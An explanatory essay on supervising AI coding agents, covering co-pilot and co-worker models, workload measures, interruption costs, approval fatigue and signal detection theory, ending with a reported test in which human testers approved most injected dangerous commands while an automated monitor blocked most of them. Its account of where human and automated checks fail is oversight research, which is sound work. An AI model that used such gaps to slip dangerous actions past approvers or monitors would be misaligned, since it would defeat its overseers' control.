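# Co-pilot and co-worker models of AI work, and the fatigue of supervising every step

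## What co-pilot and co-worker mean, and how mental effort is measured

People share work with AI in two broad ways. A *co-pilot* is an AI system that advises or drafts while a person carries out the task and decides each step. A *co-worker* is an AI system that carries out a task on its own after a person sets the goal. Much of the evidence about both comes from software development, but the same choice arises in other work. For example, a person can write a report with an AI system's help or ask it for the finished report.

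In both models, a person has to read suggestions, approve commands, correct plans or check finished work, and this supervision takes attention. It is still unclear how much, and whether someone who reviews only plans, exceptions and results tires less than someone who reviews every step.

### One bug, fixed twice

Suppose a developer has to fix a charting program whose labels vanish in dark mode. With a co-pilot, she does almost every step herself. She spends the first two minutes pasting the bug report into a chat panel and reading the suggested fix. Before she can try it, she has to get the program running on her machine with the right version of Python and the right packages, which takes until minute ten. She can paste error messages into the chat, but she has to type the commands. By minute fourteen she has put the suggested change into the right file. She runs the program, sees that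 the labels are still missing, describes the problem in the chat, edits the code, and runs it again until it works at minute twenty-five.

With a co-worker, she pastes in the same bug report, and her hands are free by minute two. The AI system finds the files, installs the packages, edits the code and runs it. At minute twelve it reports a fix. She asks which files changed, tries dark mode, finds she can't switch it off, and reports this in one sentence. The system works for another six minutes. She reads the final changes and accepts them at minute twenty-five. She has typed perhaps four sentences and spent most of the time waiting, reading and judging.

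The timings are illustrative, but the order of events follows *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), a study in which 20 students used both GitHub Copilot, a co-pilot for code, and OpenHands, an *agent*. An agent is an AI system that plans and takes several actions in a row. Participants usually copied the task description straight into either tool. One of them took about eight minutes to set up the programming environment with Copilot, whereas participants rarely messaged the agent about setup. Copilot users always ran the code themselves, while agent users tended to have the agent run it and then asked it about the result. One participant described the agent's slow stretches as "just kind of sitting there".

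Some agents can work without the developer present. Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development* describes one that takes a bug report as an assignment, works in an isolated environment, runs the tests, and submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes for someone to review. The agent then revises its changes in response to the developer's comments. The developer can also follow the session logs while the agent works, according to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, but doesn't have to.

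### Who does the work, and how finely a person supervises it

That agent is called Copilot, but it is a co-worker by any reasonable definition. GitHub, which makes it, invites developers to assign it work "just like you would a teammate" and also promises to keep them "firmly in the pilot's seat". The labels mix two separate questions: who does the work, and in how much detail a person supervises it.

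A person can supervise an AI in more or less detail. Under *step-level supervision*, she checks or approves each action or suggestion. Under *plan-level supervision*, she approves the goal and the plan and leaves the individual actions to the AI. Under *supervision by exception*, she steps in only when the AI asks for help or something looks wrong. She can also inspect only the result.

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can run under any of these. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, published when Anthropic launched a more automatic setting, explained that the default at the time required approval for every file write and every command, so a user could not start a large task and walk away. Anthropic now calls that earlier default Manual mode. In plan mode, the agent reads files and proposes changes, and the user approves the plan before any editing starts. In auto mode,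 now the usual starting point for interactive sessions, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The user hears about a problem only if the agent can't find another way to proceed, so this is supervision by exception, with software determining what counts as an exception.

| | A person supervises each step | A person supervises the plan, the exceptions or the result |
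|---|---|---|
| **A person carries out the task (co-pilot)** | A developer reads each suggested line before accepting it | A developer accepts drafted code mostly unread and judges the program by running it at the end |
| **The AI carries out the task (co-worker)** | An agent writes and runs everything, and a developer approves each edit and command | An agent works from an approved plan or an assigned bug report, and a developer reviews the finished change |

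The bottom-left cell matters most. An agent that needs approval for every command is a co-worker under step-level supervision. The developer has delegated the work but is still interrupted at every step. If she finds an afternoon of this exhausting, that is evidence about step-level approval, not about co-workers in general. Users can also combine levels of supervision, for example by approving a plan in Claude Code and then choosing to approve every edit by hand as well.

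*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the related argument that an agent's autonomy is a design decision separate from its capability. It ranks autonomy by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer, and finds that the co-pilot metaphor fits the operator, the lowest level. The consultant gives feedback on the agent's plan. The approver deals only with obstacles the agent can't resolve and consequential actions that need her approval, not with every step, so this role is close to supervision by exception. On this single scale, a capable agent that must consult its user before each action counts as having low autonomy, which puts it near the co-pilot end even though the user may never write any code. The two-way table is more useful for a question about fatigue because it separates checking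 an agent's every action from doing the work with a co-pilot's help.

### From the cockpit to the office

The term "co-pilot" comes from aviation. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*, says the metaphor implies a partner that works under human direction, converses fluently, has its own skills, helps monitor the situation and can take over tasks when needed. The pilot still makes the critical decisions and bears the responsibility.

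The comparison is slightly off, though, because a human co-pilot is a trained colleague, and most of the lessons the article draws from aviation concern the autopilot, a machine that flies the aircraft while people watch it. Pilots who watch lose track of what the system is doing and struggle to take over when it fails. Those lessons fit an AI co-worker better than an assistant that suggests the next line. One student in Chen and colleagues' study said that using the agent was "like autopilot".

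Chen and colleagues compare coding with a co-pilot to pair programming, in which two people share one screen, and coding with an agent to working with a fellow engineer. Economists have also used the terms "co-pilot" and "co-worker" in a model of how AI autonomy affects output and wages.

Researchers on older automation made finer distinctions than either metaphor does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided what a machine can take over into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function separately, to any degree from fully manual to fully automatic.

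In the dark-mode bug, the co-pilot does much of the analysis and suggests an action, while the developer supplies a good part of the information and carries out the action. An agent under step-level approval gathers the information, does the analysis and carries out the action, but leaves the person final approval of each choice, which is one part of the third function. She therefore approves actions based on facts she did not collect and reasoning she did not do. Clicking to approve takes a second, but checking an action well enough to approve it with good reason may take more effort than doing it herself.

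Parasuraman and colleagues expected such effects. They wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity" and can add new demands for coordination. They judged a design first by its effects on human performance, then by secondary criteria that included the machine's reliability and the harm bad decisions could cause.

### Workload, mental fatigue and burnout

*Workload* is the mental effort a task demands while a person is doing it. *Mental fatigue* is the tiredness and reduced performance that build up after sustained mental effort. *Burnout* is a lasting state of exhaustion and detachment caused by chronic stress at work.

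Mental workload, fatigue and burnout can easily occur separately. A developer may find ten minutes with a subtle bug very demanding and feel fine afterwards. She may also approve simple commands all afternoon, rate each one as light work, and go home tired. Neither day amounts to burnout. A lower workload in a forty-minute experiment is therefore only weak evidence about how people feel at the end of a week, and a survey that finds exhausted staff does not show which task exhausted them.

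The standard measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that NASA developed in the 1980s for work such as flying and supervising machinery. Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, define workload as the burden on a person of reaching a particular level of performance. On that view, workload depends on the task, the circumstances, and the skills and perceptions of the person doing it.

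A person fills in the index in two parts, which NASA's manual sets out. She rates six scales, each a line that the software converts to a number from 0 to 100. She also goes through all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks from each pair the one that contributed more to the workload of the task. The number of times she picks a scale, from 0 to 5, becomes its weight. The overall score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15. A developer who has just spent an hour approving an agent's commands might answer like this:

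| Scale | What she rates | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking and deciding the task took | 40 | 3 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it took | 5 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure she felt | 60 | 4 |
| Performance | How well she thinks she did (higher is worse) | 30 | 1 |
| Effort | How hard she had to work to do that well | 35 | 2 |
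| Frustration | How irritated or stressed she felt | 80 | 5 |

The weighted sum is 860, and dividing by 15 gives a workload of about 57. A plain average of the six ratings would be about 42. The weighted figure is higher because she gave the highest ratings to the things that bothered her most. The separate scales are as useful as the total. In this case, the thinking was moderately demanding, and the interruptions were the main source of strain.

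Hart and Staveland weighted the ratings because this reduced variation between people and because the sources of load differed from task to task. In a database of 3,461 sets of ratings from 247 people, made with an earlier version of the scales, weighted scores varied about 20% less between people than a single overall rating did. Ratings of time pressure accounted for 55% of the variation in overall workload in simulations of supervisory control, where the experimenters had deliberately varied time pressure, but only 13% in flight simulations. Many researchers nonetheless skip the paired comparisons and average the six ratings. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) reports that the full version yields more insight with a reasonable burden on participants, and suggests a compact form of the comparisons to reduce that burden further.

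The index has known weaknesses. HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) gives it only 38% against guidelines for building questionnaires, though it credits the index for defining workload and explaining where its items came from. People remember only part of an experience, and preconceptions affect what they report. Hart and Staveland also warn that comparisons across different types of task are not generally meaningful, because people have no fixed standard of "high workload". This is a problem for comparing writing code with reviewing an agent's code, which are arguably different types of task. However, Hart and Staveland found that people agree fairly well on which of several tasks is the heaviest, even though they disagree about the numbers.

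For studying supervision, the most serious gap in NASA-TLX is that it doesn't measure fatigue. The earlier version had a fatigue scale, but NASA's manual lists it among the scales dropped as irrelevant to workload. Hart and Staveland explain the weak link between fatigue and workload by the design of their experiments. Most of them varied the order of the conditions so that tiredness would not distort the comparison, which balanced fatigue out of the data before the researchers tested whether it mattered. A study that reports only NASA-TLX scores can show whether supervising an agent felt easier or harder, but not how tired the supervisor was afterwards.

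### Other measures and their blind spots

The simplest alternative is to ask people how tired they are, on a scale from 0 to 10, before, during and after a session. A rise over the session is some evidence of fatigue. The question takes seconds to answer, so it suits a working day. However, boredom, a bad night's sleep and the respondent's guess about what the study is for can also affect the ratings, and the ratings don't show what caused a rise. Chen and colleagues used a similar question for workload. After trying both tools, participants rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that the agent involved less cognitive load. Their answers indicate which tool they found more demanding, but not how demanding either one was.

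Researchers can avoid relying on self-report by measuring performance over time. A reviewer who catches fewer errors in the third hour than in the first, or takes longer over each, may be tired, but practice and habit also change how people work. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and a person can start approving without reading even when she doesn't feel tired. This habit is known as *approval fatigue*. Steady performance doesn't rule out tiredness either, because a tired reviewer can keep up her results for a while by trying harder. Hart and Staveland point out that people who feel overloaded may also drop tasks or lower their standards, which can look like efficiency unless the experiment measures quality as well as speed.

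Brain activity, heart rate and eye movements can indicate mental effort without relying on what people say or how well they perform. In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) cite laboratory work that combined several of these signals to estimate mental load with better than 90% accuracy. That work needed body-worn sensors and eye tracking, which they consider impractical on a submarine's watch floor, the setting they study. They propose inferring the crew's load from data the vessel already records, such as its depth and the number of nearby contacts, though they present the link between that data and human performance as a hypothesis still to be tested. Bodily signals are also ambiguous outside the laboratory, since climbing stairs or drinking coffee can raise heart rate as well as hard thinking.

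Burnout takes months to develop, so an experiment that lasts an afternoon can't detect it. Researchers usually measure it with questionnaires such as the Maslach Burnout Inventory, in which people report how often they feel drained by work or detached from it. If people are surveyed only once, researchers can't tell whether supervising AI wore them out or whether people who were already worn out had handed more of their work to AI.

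## What it costs to check one AI output

Every kind of supervision consists of individual checks, whether a person makes twenty in an hour or one at the end of the day. Each check has a *verification cost*, the time and effort she needs to decide whether an AI output is acceptable. Nearly all of that time and effort comes before and after she clicks "accept".

### From stopping to resuming

Suppose the developer with the dark-mode bug has handed it to an agent and is writing release notes while it works. The agent reports a fix that changes fourteen lines in two files. She stops mid-sentence and has to remember, or jot down, how the sentence was going to end. She recalls that she asked for readable labels in dark mode and no change to light mode. She reads the fourteen lines, then works out what they do by tracing the colour setting from the file that defines it to the function that draws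 the labels, and considering what happens if a user switches modes with a chart open. She compares that behaviour with her request and decides whether to accept the fix. If it fails in one case, she describes the case to the agent or edits the code herself. Then she returns to the release notes and tries to pick up the sentence.

Some of these stages are much harder than others because they need more working memory, the small store in which people hold information while they use it. Reading fourteen lines needs little, and the decision is quick once she knows what the code does. Working out what the code does needs a lot, because she has to keep several values and conditions in mind at once, and for the comparison she has to remember her original request as well. Stopping and resuming also use working memory, since she has to remember the half-written sentence while she thinks about colours.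 *Task Interruption in Software Development Projects* (2018) gives a similar explanation for its finding that interruptions disrupt programming and testing more than architectural or interface design.

Developers' own ratings also suggest that the middle of the check is the most demanding part. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 users of coding agents how mentally demanding they found ten supervision activities. Three ranked highest, with nearly equal shares of respondents calling them very or extremely demanding: making sense of code that they hadn't written themselves (59%), keeping up with changes spread over several files, sessions or agents (58%), and not knowing for sure whether the output was right and finished (57%). The respondents came from social media, referrals and a paid survey panel, so the percentages may not hold for developers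 in general.

### The cost of an interruption

Psychologists measure the delay in resuming a task as a *resumption lag*, the time between finishing the interrupting task and taking the next step in the original one. This lag is short in simple laboratory tasks. *Opportune moments for task interruptions* found that people needed roughly half a second extra. In *The Impact of a Mnemonic Acronym*, people following a memorised procedure took about 2 seconds to resume after short interruptions and 4 after long ones.

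Programmers take far longer to resume an interrupted task than laboratory participants do. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2018) cites an analysis of 86 programmers by Parnin and Rugaber, who found that the programmers resumed only a small percentage of interrupted tasks in less than a minute. That isn't surprising, because a laboratory participant has to remember a position in a sequence, while a programmer has to rebuild a picture of what the code does. People also make more errors in interrupted tasks and often forget to return to them, according to *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts*. Earlier studies cited in *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions* found that interruptions cause more errors and longer delays for people with less working memory capacity.

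The timing of an interruption also matters. In *On the need for attention-aware systems*, Bailey and Konstan (2006) gave 50 people short tasks such as adding numbers or answering questions about a passage. Everyone also handled the same extra items, such as choosing a headline for a news summary, which appeared in the middle of a task for one group and between tasks for the other. The group interrupted mid-task took 3% to 27% longer to complete the tasks, made twice as many errors and reported 31% to 106% more annoyance.

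This favours a final check over approving each step. The developer can finish her paragraph before reviewing a completed change. She can also delay answering a permission request, but the agent may sit idle until she does, so she has a reason to stop writing at once.

Interruptions can also make work more stressful and effortful without slowing it down. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) had 48 people, mostly students, play a human resources manager answering three batches of a dozen emails. During two of the batches, a "supervisor" contacted them every two minutes with a question. Not counting the time spent on the questions, people finished the interrupted batches in about 20.5 minutes, compared with 22.8 for the uninterrupted one. They made no more errors and wrote slightly shorter emails. But they reported more stress (above 9 on a 20-point scale, compared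 with about 7) and more effort (above 11, compared with 9.5). Mark and colleagues suggest that people hurried to make up for the time they expected to lose.

The supervisor's questions about human resources were no less disruptive than those about a company party. An agent may therefore disrupt its user even when it asks about the project she is working on.

### When the check is worth making

A simple rule shows how these costs add up. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Let *a* be the time a person spends instructing the AI, *v* the time she spends checking, *p* the chance that the output needs repair, *r* the time a repair takes, and *d* the time she would need to do the task herself. Using the AI saves time when

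*a + v + p·r < d*

Suppose the task would take her 30 minutes to do herself. Instructing the AI takes 3 minutes, and a 30% chance of a 15-minute repair adds 4.5 minutes on average. The remaining time depends on how she checks the output.

| How she checks | Minutes checking and resuming | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One final check of 10 minutes | 10 | 17.5 |
| Twenty checks of 1 minute, no time to resume | 20 | 27.5 |
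| Twenty checks of 1 minute, half a minute to resume after each | 30 | 37.5 |
| Twenty checks of 1 minute, a full minute to resume after each | 40 | 47.5 |

With the final check, she saves 12.5 minutes compared with fixing the bug herself. With twenty step checks and half a minute to resume her own work after each, she loses 7.5 minutes. The step checks save time only if she gets back to her work within 7.5 seconds each time. People in laboratory tasks manage that, but most programmers apparently don't. She could avoid switching by only watching the agent, but then she spends the time waiting.

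The example favors the final check because it assumes that a repair takes the same time whenever she finds the error. If the agent misreads the request at step three, she can correct it there if she is checking every step. If she checks only at the end, the agent will have built seventeen more steps on the mistake. With one final check and a 30% chance that a repair is needed, the AI still saves time as long as the average repair takes less than about 57 minutes, which is a generous limit. But late discovery can make repairs more likely as well as longer, since slips that she would have corrected along the way accumulate. If the chance doubles to 60%, the limit falls to about 28 minutes.

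She may also miss the error. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 55% had difficulty reviewing large or multi-file changes, and 51% found it difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible. The rule leaves out missed errors, which can easily outweigh everything it includes. A 5% chance of letting through a mistake that later takes up an eight-hour day adds 24 minutes on average, almost twice the time the final check saved. Step checks miss errors too, so the comparison depends on how many more a final check lets through, which will vary a lot from task to task.

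Many developers already reason roughly this way. Wu and colleagues found that 59% work without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 38% when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task. About half also work without one to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill, which a rule based only on minutes leaves out. A harder problem is that people have to guess most of the numbers in advance, and their guesses can be badly wrong.

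### What early studies measured

The first detailed measurements of checking time come from *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), which studied 21 programmers using GitHub Copilot. They used a since-outdated version from August 2022 that suggested code whenever the programmer paused. Each programmer spent up to about 20 minutes on a set task, then watched a recording and labelled what they had been doing from moment to moment. On average, they spent 22.4% of the session checking suggestions, more than on any other activity, including writing new code (14%). Checking and editing suggestions together took 34.3%.

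The programmers often accepted a suggestion before checking it, for example because Copilot was offering a function line by line and a single line made no sense alone. These checks took 15 seconds on average, although a log that stopped at acceptance would have recorded 3. The programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted this way, compared with 18% of those they had verified first. Acceptance rates are therefore a poor guide to how much checking a tool requires.

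Mozannar and colleagues had no comparison group without Copilot, so the 22.4% can't be read as a net loss. Some of that time replaced typing or searching the web, and 17 of the 21 programmers agreed that Copilot helped them finish faster.

That kind of impression can be wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers completed 246 real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

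Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took only about 9% of the developers' time when they could use AI, and waiting for it took another 4%. In the Copilot study, waiting took about the same share and checking took a much larger one, but the tasks and tools were too different for a close comparison. Much of the trouble came from repairing the output. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs, and all of them said they had to modify its code. When a developer rejects an output, the time spent prompting, reading and testing is mostly wasted. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before he threw the changes away and solved it himself.

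Work can be easier even when it takes longer. One developer said that using AI "felt like less effort", another noticed no difference, and 69% of developers kept using the AI code editor after the trial. Becker and colleagues considered whether developers were accepting slower work because it was easier, but they didn't measure effort directly and judged the evidence unclear.

The 19% slowdown isn't a reliable estimate for current tools. METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In its February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for ten developers from the first trial and by 4% for the new recruits. Both uncertainty ranges included no change. The true speedup was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers held back some tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. METR calls the result very weak evidence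 about the size of the gain. The median respondent in METR's May 2026 survey reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's staff, who knew how far off such reports had been, gave the lowest estimates of any group for how much AI had increased the value of their work.

### Effort over six tasks

A Microsoft experiment measured mental effort across a whole project. Employees of a multinational IT services company had six tasks, which together turned a set of documents into a standard operating procedure and training materials. Twenty-six had Copilot (here, Microsoft's general office assistant) and 22 did not. After each task, they rated their mental effort from 1 to 10. The ratings fell by an average of 6.3% per task with Copilot and rose by about 2% per task without it.

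If both groups had started at 5 and those changes had compounded, the Copilot users would have ended at about 3.6 and the others at about 5.5, a difference people would notice by the end of an afternoon. This is consistent with Copilot slowing the build-up of fatigue, but the Copilot users' effort might also have fallen because they were getting used to the tool or could reuse earlier drafts in later tasks.

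The size of the effect is uncertain. The groups were small and Microsoft reports no margins of error, so a few unusual participants could account for part of the gap. Participants knew whether they had Copilot, which may have influenced their ratings. Microsoft's claim that Copilot users found the work "five times less draining" is hard to interpret without the underlying scores. Microsoft also sells Copilot, so it had an interest in a favourable result. A larger, independent repetition would provide much stronger evidence than this study.

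Still, the direction of Microsoft's result is believable. Microsoft reports that the Copilot users' documents scored higher on comprehensiveness and structure, which suggests that they didn't save effort by doing sloppy work. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 72% said that agents reduced the mental effort their tasks required, even though many found supervision demanding. Checking can be hard work and still take less effort than the drafting it replaces. However, Microsoft compared Copilot with no AI, so its result can't show which way of supervising AI is less tiring. Chen and colleagues' comparison of a co-pilot with an agent is more relevant to that question.

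### Review time in 2026

Now that agents write whole changes, much of the checking happens in code review, and reviewing seems to be the task where AI saves the least time. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice about the time they spent on six kinds of task. By the second survey, 82% said they spent less time writing code. Reviewing was the only task that took no less time on average. Some developers had become less cautious over the months, while others said they spent more and more time asking whether the code was correct, secure and maintainable.

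Company records show a similar strain. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose technology chief had announced a target of doubling output with AI. After the announcement, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also received about 9% more human comments, but went through no more rounds of revision.

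The 20% is elapsed time, which includes time a change spends waiting in a queue while nobody works on it. The AI-written changes may also have been more complex in ways that their size didn't capture. The number of checks probably matters more for fatigue, since each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle as before. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, describes the same trend on a larger scale, in data on 22,000 developers from the analytics company Faros AI. Review time in that data had grown several times faster than individual productivity by May 2026.

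One response is to stop requiring human review. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review, which takes 10% to 15% of developers' working hours at large organisations, is no longer worth the time because AI reviewers now instantly catch most of what a person would. The argument depends on how many serious errors only a person would notice. A study by He and colleagues provides some support, finding that the share of changes developers later had to undo did not rise when automated review replaced part of the human review at the company. But that measure misses defects that surface slowly or that people patch without undoing the change. The Faros data are evidence against the argument, since bugs per developer and incidents per pull request also grew several times faster than productivity.

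## Why people stop reading what they approve

A developer who approves an agent's commands one by one may face dozens or hundreds of requests a day. Nearly all are for harmless actions, such as listing files or running tests, and after enough of them she may click "approve" without reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this approval fatigue to the amount of clicking.

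People may stop reading what they approve because they are tired, as the word "fatigue" suggests. They may also click "approve" out of habit, or because they have sensibly concluded that the next request will be as harmless as the last two hundred. The cause matters because a break might cure tiredness but won't change a correct belief that danger is rare.

### Watching a clock

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied how long radar operators on aircraft could keep watch before they started to miss things. In his test, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, people watched a pointer move around a white surface, one step per second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, the pointer skipped a step, and they had to report it. After the first half hour they missed far more skips, and they did not recover for the rest of the session. This tendency to detect fewer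 rare events as one keeps watching is called the *vigilance decrement*.

A half-hour break restored performance completely. A telephone message urging people to try harder also improved it sharply. But when Mackworth warned people that a danger period was coming and that they should expect more skips, they did no better. Other laboratories found similar declines. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, includes results from three of them, in which people detected roughly 67% to 85% of signals at first and about 50% to 75% by the end of the session.

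Watching for signals is hard and stressful, Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) argue in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*. Psychologists had long assumed that people missed signals because they became drowsy. Ultrasound measurements of blood flow in the brain linked worse detection to a change in mental resources, and people became less engaged and more distressed as they watched, especially on harder tasks. Grier et al. (2003) also attribute the misses to a loss of mental resources rather than to falling arousal.

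Workload ratings also suggest that monitoring is hard. An analysis cited in *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index* found that NASA-TLX scores averaged about 52 out of 100 across 174 monitoring tasks, compared with about 42 for driving a car. Hart and Staveland warned about comparing different types of task, so the ten-point gap is only a rough guide. Display design also affects workload. In the same validation study, people monitoring patients rated their workload at about 55 with conventional displays and 40 with displays designed to make the patient's condition easier to grasp.

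Approving commands differs from watching a clock because the agent stops and waits for an answer. The developer can't overlook a request as she might overlook a skipped step on the clock, but she can still fail to read it. The closest parallel is research on people who inspect one item after another, such as bags at an airport, and have to give an answer for each one.

### The rarer the target, the more people miss

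*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the items were targets, and 30% when only 1% were. This *low-prevalence effect* depends on how often targets appear, so it doesn't require a long session, unlike the vigilance decrement, which depends on how long a person has been watching. Someone approving an agent's commands is exposed to both effects.

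People search less thoroughly when they expect to find nothing. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they answer "nothing there" sooner and look at fewer objects in each bag. Habit can also contribute, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes how people who have given the same answer many times start to give it before they have finished looking. Radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too, so training doesn't remove it.

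### When approving is the sensible choice

Signal detection theory separates two reasons a person might miss a dangerous request. Her *sensitivity* may be low, meaning she has trouble telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, or her *criterion* may be high, meaning a request has to look very suspicious before she objects.

Suppose she gives every request a suspicion score. Dangerous requests score higher on average than harmless ones, but the scores overlap because some harmless requests look alarming and some dangerous ones look routine. Sensitivity is the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the score above which she objects. If she raises it, she makes fewer needless objections but lets more dangerous requests through.

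Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, give the formula for the average value of any criterion:

*EV = α·h·P(catch) + α·m·P(miss) + (1 − α)·a·P(false alarm) + (1 − α)·j·P(correct approval)*

Here *α* is the share of requests that are dangerous. The other letters are the values of catching a dangerous request (*h*), missing one (*m*), objecting to a harmless one (*a*) and approving a harmless one (*j*). The probabilities of a catch and a miss apply only to dangerous requests, and the other two probabilities apply only to harmless ones.

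If she lowers her criterion slightly, she gains some catches and pays for some extra false alarms. The best criterion is the point where the gain and the cost are equal. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* states the same condition: the two curves of scores cross there, once each is weighted by how common its category is and how much is at stake. In practice, she should object when

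*P(evidence | dangerous) / P(evidence | harmless) > [(1 − α) / α] × [(j − a) / (h − m)]*

The left side is how many times more likely she would be to see this evidence if the request were dangerous than if it were harmless. On the right, the first bracket is the odds that the request is harmless, and the second is the harm from a needless objection divided by the benefit of catching a dangerous request.

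Some invented numbers show how much the odds matter. Suppose a needless objection costs her one minute, a missed dangerous command costs an eight-hour day, and her sensitivity is 1.5. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the best she can do is this:

| Share of requests that are dangerous | How many times likelier the evidence must be under danger | Dangerous requests she catches | Harmless requests she refuses |
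|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.2 | 96% | 62% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.1 | 60% | 11% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 21 | 10% | 0.3% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in all three rows. When one request in a hundred is dangerous, she should object even to requests that look more harmless than dangerous. When only one in ten thousand is dangerous, the best policy lets nine out of ten dangerous requests through, so a low catch rate doesn't prove she was careless.

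However, the result depends heavily on how much damage a missed command does. If it did a hundred times as much, for example by deleting a customer database, the last row would look almost the same as the first, and she should question most of what she sees. People who approve nearly everything are reasonable only if they are right about both how rare dangerous commands are and how much damage they do. Someone who has never seen an agent delete anything may well underestimate the damage.

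The formula also assumes that she has already looked at the evidence, and looking takes time. Suppose that careful reading would catch every dangerous command and clicking through would catch none. If a dangerous command would cause an eight-hour loss, reading is worth at most 29 seconds per request when one request in a thousand is dangerous, and about 3 seconds when one in ten thousand is. Few people can work out in three seconds what an unfamiliar command does. *The vigilance decrement* recounts that some early vigilance researchers thought the important decision was whether to attend to the display at all.

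Experiments on rare targets mostly support the criterion explanation. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion shifted towards answering "nothing there" by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. The smaller studies found the largest shifts, so the true average shift is probably smaller.

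Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people were told after every item whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. A developer gets similar feedback each time she approves a command and the agent carries on without trouble. The comparison is imperfect because a harmful command may cause no visible trouble until much later.

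### What tiredness changes

Fatigue can also lower sensitivity. Suppose the developer in the middle row of the table gets tired and her sensitivity falls from 1.5 to 1. Even with the best criterion for that sensitivity, she catches 41% of dangerous requests instead of 60%, and still refuses about 11% of harmless ones. If she had only raised her criterion, she would refuse fewer requests of both kinds. So in principle, researchers can tell the two changes apart by counting refusals of harmless requests.

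Researchers have argued for sixty years about why people detect less the longer they watch. *The vigilance decrement* reports that by the late 1970s, studies usually found that people's criteria for reporting a signal became stricter as they watched. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell signals from other items, also seemed to fall when items came quickly and people had to compare each with a standard they held in memory. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions then found lower sensitivity in most of them.

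A group led by Thomson challenged that conclusion in 2016. In many modern tasks, people raise almost no false alarms from the start, so a stricter criterion can only reduce the number of targets they catch, which looks just like a loss of sensitivity. The group asked people to pick out names of four-legged animals and included names of other animals to tempt them into errors. Comparing only responses to the targets and the tempting words, the researchers found that the criterion became stricter over time while sensitivity stayed the same. Critics replied that Thomson's group had ignored much of the earlier evidence. More recent analyses add a third explanation, lapses, in which a person fails to respond for a while.

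One explanation of the stricter criterion does not involve tiredness. According to the psychologist Craig, people start a session expecting more targets than there are, then report fewer as they find how few there are. His analysis of 30 published studies supported this. Someone who is learning how rare danger is can therefore perform much like someone who is tiring. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that several causes probably operate at once, to different degrees in different tasks.

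### One dangerous command in each session

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest direct test of how people approve an agent's commands. It had hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing harmful ran either way.

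The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number of disagreements, and the rest of the comparison follows from those totals:

| | The automated check blocked it | The automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **The tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **The tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

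Adding the testers to the automated check would have stopped only six more commands. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. This suggests that the commands the check missed were also hard for people to spot, so a person paying this little attention is a poor backup. But six is a small number, and a more careful reader might have stopped many more.

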